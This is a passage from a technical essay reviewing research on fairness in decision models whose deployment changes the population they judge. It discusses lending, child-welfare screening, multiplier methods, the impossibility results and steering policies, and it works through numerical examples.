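Suppose a default costs the lender 1,000 dollars and a repaid loan earns 250. The lender breaks even on applicants with an 80 percent chance of repaying. If repaying raises that chance to 85 percent, the next loan to the same person earns 62.50 dollars on average. Since 80 percent of these applicants repay, approving one now adds an average of 50 dollars in later profit (own calculation from the paper's formula). The lender could therefore approve applicants slightly below the break-even point and still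 make a profit on average.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policies that give some weight to the worse-off group. It applies when approving that group's break-even applicants leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. For any policy that gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy then does at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group after deployment, and strictly better for one of them. If fairness means equal losses for both groups, the result needs further conditions, because the lender may then reject more people from the better-off group.

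A gain for the lender doesn't always mean borrowers are better off. A lender that measures success by accuracy can also gain when a default lowers someone's score, because that person becomes easier to classify. The biased coin in the first section had the same problem. Valdrighi and colleagues use real US credit scores in their experiments, but they chose how much a repayment or default changes a score.

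### Evidence from systems in use

To test these results directly, researchers would have to measure the same fairness criterion before and after an organisation introduced a model. None of the studies in this section does so. The Swiss study uses real decisions and outcomes, but its algorithmic policies are simulated. Zezulka and Genin mention a pilot from 2012 to 2014 in which the canton of Freiburg gave caseworkers predictions of how long people would stay unemployed, but they don't examine its effect on fairness.

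The closest evidence comes from Coston and colleagues, who analysed more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the outcome is whether someone reports the family again within six months. The study examined a model that predicts the risk of another report if staff do not investigate. The model appeared miscalibrated by race when they compared its predictions with the observed outcomes, because staff had investigated calls about Black families more often and investigation lowered the risk of another report. After they adjusted for this, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

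Ignoring the effect of investigations also made a model worse at finding children in danger. If staff investigated half of all calls, a model trained on observed outcomes would find just over half of the cases in which authorities later removed the child from home, while the model that predicts risk if no one investigates would find 73 percent.

This is evidence that an intervention can distort a fairness measure, but staff chose the interventions in the historical data, and the study doesn't measure what happened after a model changed those decisions. Zezulka and Genin suggest partly randomising decisions so that researchers can evaluate a policy after it is introduced. Randomly leaving some flagged people without help would also restore positivity. That may be acceptable for a training course with too few places, but a child-welfare agency could hardly do it with children it believes to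 be in danger.

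## Methods that enforce fairness on the population they create

Zezulka and Genin forecast how a planned policy would change the gap between groups, but they don't search for a policy. A primal-dual method could do so by treating the gap as an induced constraint.

### A fairness gap with a multiplier

Suppose the lender wants the approval rates of groups A and B to differ by at most 5 percentage points. Let r_A and r_B be the rates among the people who apply once the rule is in force. The limit |r_A − r_B| ≤ 0.05 then splits into two induced constraints, one for each direction, with a multiplier each:

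λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η(r̂_A − r̂_B − 0.05))

λ₂ ← max(0, λ₂ + η(r̂_B − r̂_A − 0.05)),

where r̂_A and r̂_B are the rates measured on the current deployment. If the lender approves 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B, and η = 0.5, λ₁ rises by 0.075 and λ₂ falls by 0.125 or stops at zero.

A single multiplier on the absolute gap would keep rising because of sampling noise, even if the groups were equal. If both true rates are 50 percent and each round brings 100 applicants per group, the measured absolute gap averages 5.6 points (own calculation). With the two signed constraints, the random errors cancel over time.

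The bounds on regret and violation also need convex constraints. Capping the gap in both directions therefore requires r_A − r_B and its negative to be convex, which is possible only if r_A − r_B is linear in the decision. Approval rates rarely are. In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed and average 60 in one group and 50 in the other. With a cap of 15 points, a lender may use a cut-off of 40 or 70, where the gap is 14 points, but not 55, where it is 38. From a cut-off of 54, following the constraint's gradient would move the lender down towards 41, even if the best permitted cut-off is 69 (own calculation).

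Feedback can bend a gap that used to be linear. Suppose the chance of approval is θᵀx, and the average features of group g move from μ_g to μ_g + k_gθ. The gap becomes

θᵀ(μ_A − μ_B) + (k_A − k_B)‖θ‖².

Unless both groups respond equally strongly, one of the two signed constraints is concave (own derivation).

If B's approval rate must be at least 80 percent of A's, the lender can multiply out the ratio and require 0.8r_A − r_B ≤ 0, which is again a difference of averages. This doesn't work for a gap in true positive rates, because each rate is itself a ratio, and its denominator changes with the decision when outcomes react. Multiplying out then leaves products of the two groups' averages, which needn't be convex (own derivation).

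None of the four proposals below relies on a convex gap.

### Learning a policy while the population changes

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reviews studies in which enforcing fairness in every round still led to harm or disparity in the long run. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), Yin, Raab and colleagues instead constrain total unfairness over many rounds. This allows a policy to produce worse results at first if they lead to a better population later.

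This approach uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error how its actions change a situation. The state is the current joint distribution of features, outcomes and group membership. The action is a classifier, for example one cut-off per group. The next state depends on both the current state and the action, in a way the algorithm doesn't know, whereas under a distribution map the population depends only on the classifier. The goal is a policy that earns the highest total reward over H steps while keeping the total of (1 − disparity) at or above a set level c.

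The disparity can also be a gap in the population, such as the difference between the groups' qualification rates. The classifier affects that gap only by changing the population, so a primal-dual method without the shift term couldn't reduce it, just as it couldn't use prices to balance the power grid (own observation).

Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, runs for K episodes of H steps. In each episode it does the following:

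1. Estimate from past data how much reward and how much fairness each action leads to by the end of the episode. Add a bonus for actions in situations it has rarely seen.
2. Choose actions at random, favouring those with a high value of reward + λ × fairness.
3. Raise λ if the estimated total fairness V̂ is below c, and lower it otherwise: λ ← λ + η(c − V̂), kept between zero and a cap.

The cap is H/s, where s is the slack from Slater's condition. V̂ is a forecast that includes the bonus. While the algorithm has little data, this forecast is too optimistic, so λ rises more slowly than the measured disparity would justify (own observation).

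Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, cumulative regret and cumulative unfairness beyond the limit both grow no faster than H²√(d³K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe a state and an action. Square-root growth in K is standard, but the constants are large. Neither total can exceed HK, so the bound is informative only once K exceeds H²d³. One of their experiments uses H = 100 and d = 64, which would require about 2.6 billion episodes even if every other constant were 1 (own calculation).

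As with cumulative violation, a fair episode can offset an unfair one. The theorem also holds whatever state each episode starts from. If an episode starts where the last one ended, the benchmark policy starts there too, so regret does not count any lasting damage that earlier episodes did to the population (own observation).

The proof assumes that rewards, disparities and transitions are linear in the d features. In the experiments, a neural network learned these features in advance from 100,000 samples collected under a random policy. A lender could hardly collect such data from real applicants. The network learned to predict only rewards and disparities, not transitions, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the linearity of the transitions remains an assumption.

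In the simulations, people copy the more successful members of their own group. Each round multiplies a group's qualification rate by the average payoff of its qualified members, divided by the group's average payoff. If half the group is qualified, and qualified members have an average payoff of 1.2 while the others have 0.8, the rate rises from 50 to 60 percent.

Lenient acceptance lowers qualification in this population because people can get accepted without the effort of qualifying. A myopic policy with a penalty on unequal acceptance rates accepts many people early, which lowers qualification. L-UCBFair gives up some correct acceptances at the start and brings both groups to high qualification rates, which allows more correct acceptances later. The pattern was similar with features from US census data, where groups were defined by sex and qualification meant an income above $50,000.

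In the synthetic environment, L-UCBFair did not equalize acceptance rates better than the myopic policy, although equal acceptance rates were the constraint. The myopic policy's disparity was at most 0.002 in any state. L-UCBFair's average disparity fell during 2,000 training iterations but stayed above 0.1, equivalent to a constant gap of at least 20 percentage points (own calculation).

Yin and colleagues also tried a standard deep-learning method without guarantees. The method's weight on disparity rises from near zero to one over each episode on a fixed schedule, with no multiplier that reacts to violations. It had a lower loss than L-UCBFair when the target was equal qualification rates.

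### Stable points that drive a group away

Repeated retraining can drive a minority group out of the user population. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a service predicts a single number for everyone. The true value is 1 for group A, which makes up 70 percent of users, and 0 for group B. Under squared loss the best prediction is 0.7, which is closer to A's true value. In each round, A's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the groups' losses. It rises from 70 percent to 74, 79, 85, 91 and 99.8, and in the sixth round B is gone (own calculation from the paper's formula). The process has then reached a stable point, where the model makes no errors on the remaining users.

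A group can also stay and be worse off. In another of their examples, each person has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and everyone above 0.5 is qualified. Group A, again 70 percent of the population, can raise its feature much more than B can. Retraining raises the cut-off to 0.625, where it exactly offsets A's manipulation. The model then classifies everyone in A correctly, but only 88 percent of B. All its errors are rejections of qualified people in B, and it rejects nearly a quarter of them (own calculation).

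A natural remedy is to retrain with a penalty on the variance of the groups' losses, but this can make the objective non-convex, because the variance is the average of the squared losses minus the square of the average loss. Jin and colleagues show this for two data points and squared loss, where the penalised objective has a curvature of −0.4 at one parameter value. The data in that example don't react to the model, so retraining would still settle immediately. The example shows only that the convergence theorem no longer applies. In a separate simulation with groups that do react, retraining with this penalty failed to converge.

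They also argue that robust optimisation, which gives more weight to the group with the higher loss, can oscillate. In their example, the prediction alternates forever between 0.2 and −0.2 because they choose the weights for the previous model and then fit the new model to those weights. Solving the robust problem as they define it instead gives a prediction of 0 at once, with equal shares and equal losses (own calculation).

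Instead of these methods, they propose three others, where ρ sets the strength of the correction:

- Add ρ times the average of the squared group losses. This keeps the convex part of the variance and drops the subtraction.
- Add ρ times the average of the squared individual losses, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group.
- Multiply each group's weight by 1 + ρ times its loss in the previous round.

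Without a correction, retraining in their model converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε here also limits how much of a difference between two populations remains after a round. Since β is at least γ, this condition requires ε to be below ½. Each round must therefore remove more than half of any difference between two populations, which excludes the example of the disappearing minority.

With the squared penalties, Jin and colleagues replace β by (1 + 2ρℓ̄)β, where ℓ̄ is the largest possible loss. Their proof leaves out part of the derivative of the squared loss, so for ordinary squared error the factor should be 1 + 6ρℓ̄. If β = γ, ℓ̄ = 1 and ρ = 1, the condition becomes ε < 1/8, compared with 1/4 in the paper and 1/2 without a penalty (own derivation). Convergence under a stronger correction is therefore guaranteed only if people react less.

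In a two-group model where only the groups' shares change, they prove that raising ρ never widens the loss gap at the stable point, assuming the larger group always has the lower loss. However, a fixed ρ does not limit the gap. A multiplier would raise ρ until the gap was small enough, but each increase would make convergence harder to guarantee.

A penalty may also fail to keep a group from leaving. In the example that starts at 70 percent, the best prediction stays closer to A's value however large ρ is, so A's share keeps growing. Even with an unlimited ρ, B still disappears, in the thirteenth round instead of the sixth (own calculation).

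The experiments avoid this problem by guaranteeing each group a minimum share. They used simulated data, the credit data with groups defined by age, and images of handwritten digits. A larger ρ generally reduced the loss gap, but no method was best throughout. On the images, where a neural network violates the theorem's conditions, two of the three methods became unstable at ρ = 0.3.

### Escaping the impossibility of joint fairness

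Each method so far enforces one fairness criterion. In 2016 and 2017, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that equal error rates and equal predictive values cannot both hold unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the outcome is equally common in both.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If a model approves a share T of qualified people and a share F of unqualified people, and a share π of the group is qualified, then

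share of approved people who are qualified = πT/(πT + (1 − π)F).

With T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, the predictive value is 80 percent for a group in which half are qualified and 50 percent for one in which a fifth are. Equal error rates therefore lead to unequal predictive values unless π is the same in both groups.

In a fixed population, the decision-maker can't change π, but Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, point out that a policy can change it when people respond. They look for a policy that equalises outcomes, approval rates, error rates and predictive values across groups, all measured after people have responded. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, they avoid ratios by requiring three averages to match: the share who are qualified, the share approved, and the share who are both.

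Such a policy doesn't always exist. Suppose an employer hires everyone whose interview score exceeds a cut-off, and the score depends only on a worker's productivity and chance. Equal error rates then require the same cut-off for both groups, under which a group that starts with lower skills or pays more for training ends up less productive. In a related model where workers choose whether to qualify, equal treatment is possible only if nobody in either group qualifies.

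Somerstep and colleagues prove that the goal becomes achievable when the employer scores enough separate skills, including some that workers can improve and some they can't. The proof assumes normally distributed skills, quadratic training costs and only one kind of disadvantage. The table shows how this can work, using our own example within their model, in which training costs workers in D twice as much as workers in A and the groups are otherwise identical at the start.

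| Skill | Raises productivity | Trainable | Weight for A | Weight for D | Training by A | Training by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | 1 | – | – |

Workers train each skill in proportion to its weight divided by their cost. The double weight on skill 1 makes up for D's higher cost, so productivity rises equally in both groups. The other weights then give both groups the same distribution of scores and the same link between score and productivity. All the group criteria hold, and average spending on training is also equal. But to achieve this, the employer rewards workers in A for learning something useless, and two workers with identical skills can get different scores because they belong to different groups.

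The algorithm finds a policy using a version of dual ascent that accounts for people's responses and keeps the sum of the multipliers at or below a cap B. It computes the responses from a model, without deploying any policies during the search. Somerstep and colleagues assume that this model is correct and that a solver exists for the policy step. If the model is wrong, the multipliers enforce equality in the predicted population, which differs from the one the policy creates.

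The remaining violation is at most about 1/B plus a sampling error of order 1/√n, where B is the cap and n is the size of the smaller group's sample. Reducing the 1/B term to 0.01 requires a cap of about 100. With that cap, the worst-case bound guarantees a solution accurate to 0.01 only after about a billion rounds of computation (own calculation).

These constraints aren't convex either, so in the theory the employer may draw a policy at random. Risks and constraint values are then linear in the probabilities of the draw, which restores the saddle point needed to use the multipliers. This assumes that people respond to the policy drawn and not to the lottery. The constraints also hold only on average over draws. Suppose one policy creates a 20-point gap in favour of A and another creates a 20-point gap in favour of D. Tossing a coin between them satisfies a limit of zero, but the population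 has a 20-point gap whichever policy is drawn (own example).

The experiment uses the version without random draws, on 500 simulated workers with ten skills each. D starts with lower skills and also pays more for training, a combination the theorem doesn't cover. The algorithm almost eliminated the violations on these workers, but some remained when the policy was applied to 500 new workers.

### Changing what a decision is worth

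In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026), the decision-maker also equalises base rates, but by changing the consequences of approval. Each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule, and compliance has a private cost. A noisy test then determines the person's chance of approval, and approval is worth r to them. If people who comply are approved at rate T and others at rate F, a person complies when their cost is at most r(T − F). Penn and Patty call r the *stakes* and allow it to differ between groups.

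Penn and Patty's mechanism has two stages, the first of which equalises error rates by adding randomness. Suppose the test puts 80 percent of compliers and 20 percent of non-compliers above a threshold in group X, but 60 and 40 percent in group Y. In X, the mechanism approves 72 percent of people above the threshold and 44 percent of those below it. In Y, it approves 100 percent of those above and 17 percent of those below. In both groups, compliers then have about a 67 percent chance of approval and non-compliers about a 50 percent chance (own calculation from their formulas). The rule for X loses most of its accuracy because the test for Y is poor. They present the construction as an existence proof and don't recommend it for a particular use.

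The second stage sets the stakes so that both groups comply equally often. The groups then have equal error rates, base rates and predictive values. The table shows the paper's three examples, with normally distributed costs and E = T − F. A person with a negative cost would rather comply anyway.

| Costs in X: mean, standard deviation | Costs in Y | Stakes for X and Y | Compliance without stakes | Compliance with stakes |
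|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 and 1/E | 50% and 16% | 50% in both |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2/E for both | 50% and 16% | 84% in both |
| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | −2/E for both | 50% and 84% | 16% in both |

When one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, as in the top row, equal stakes always leave that group complying less, so equal compliance requires unequal stakes. There, Y's stakes must exceed X's by 1/E, which is 6 with the approval rates above, so a less informative test requires a larger difference (own derivation). When the two cost distributions cross at a positive cost, as in the middle row, equal stakes can produce equal compliance. When they cross only at a negative cost, equal stakes can do so only by punishing compliance.

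To use the mechanism, a decision-maker must know the cost distributions. One who can observe compliance could instead learn the stakes gradually, by raising Y's stakes in proportion to the compliance gap. This resembles a multiplier update. It needs no gradient because higher stakes always increase compliance when T is above F. In the top row, with E = 1/6 and a step size of 10, the gap falls from 34 points to 17, 6 and 2 over three updates (own calculation).

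### Where the unequal treatment goes

Penn and Patty credit Somerstep and colleagues with the idea of equalising base rates, but object that the approach relies on the population drifting to a state where group differences disappear. They argue that some inequalities are structural and don't correct themselves.

The objection is only partly justified. In the hiring model, training stays permanently more expensive for D, and the policy compensates for the difference without removing it. Penn and Patty's own guarantee also holds only at equilibrium, after people have responded. Neither paper limits unfairness before equilibrium is reached.

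Their stronger point is that performative reform depends on treating groups differently, and that this should be stated openly. Somerstep and colleagues write that an employer could equalise the representation of men and women while treating both fairly, but their definition of equal treatment compares only group rates. The table of skills meets that definition even though its scoring rules are openly different. With stakes, the difference is easier to see and debate because it is one number per group. But the randomised test also uses different rules for X and Y, so this mechanism can treat people differently through both the stakes and the test.

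Changing weights requires several measurable skills and a good model of how people train. Changing stakes works with a single test score, but only if the decision-maker controls the consequences, as a tax authority controls fines. Changing stakes can't help when the behaviour being judged is already in the past, as with a criminal record.

Both approaches use group membership, which may be illegal in hiring or lending. Penn and Patty cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US case which held that a formally neutral rule needs justification if it has a disparate impact. They show when equal stakes have such an impact, but leave open whether unequal stakes are the right remedy.

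### Whether steering people counts

A decision-maker who changes people until they fit an induced constraint has arguably met it, because the constraint by definition applies to the population that the decision creates. Every deployed rule changes that population somehow, so there is no untouched population to use instead. Somerstep and colleagues add that the usual group criteria are only imperfect signs of the real aim, removing injustice. A policy that gives both groups the same skills comes closer to that aim than one that leaves the groups unequal and adjusts its errors to compensate.

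The argument against these methods is that equality can also come from making people worse off. In the bottom row of the stakes table, both groups end at 16 percent compliance, lower than where either started. In Jin and colleagues' example, the loss gap disappears because the minority has left. People who face the policy before the population settles may never benefit from the equality it produces, and those who respond bear the burden of changing.

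Steering satisfies the constraint as written, but the objections show that an equality constraint alone is an incomplete statement of fairness. A decision-maker can add further induced constraints, each of which can have its own multiplier. Penn and Patty require that no group comply less than it would without the policy, and a lender could likewise set a minimum for each group's share of applicants. In the bottom row, the compliance requirement rules out equal stakes, but stakes of 2/E for X and zero for Y would raise X's compliance from 50 to 84 percent and leave Y's at 84 (own calculation).
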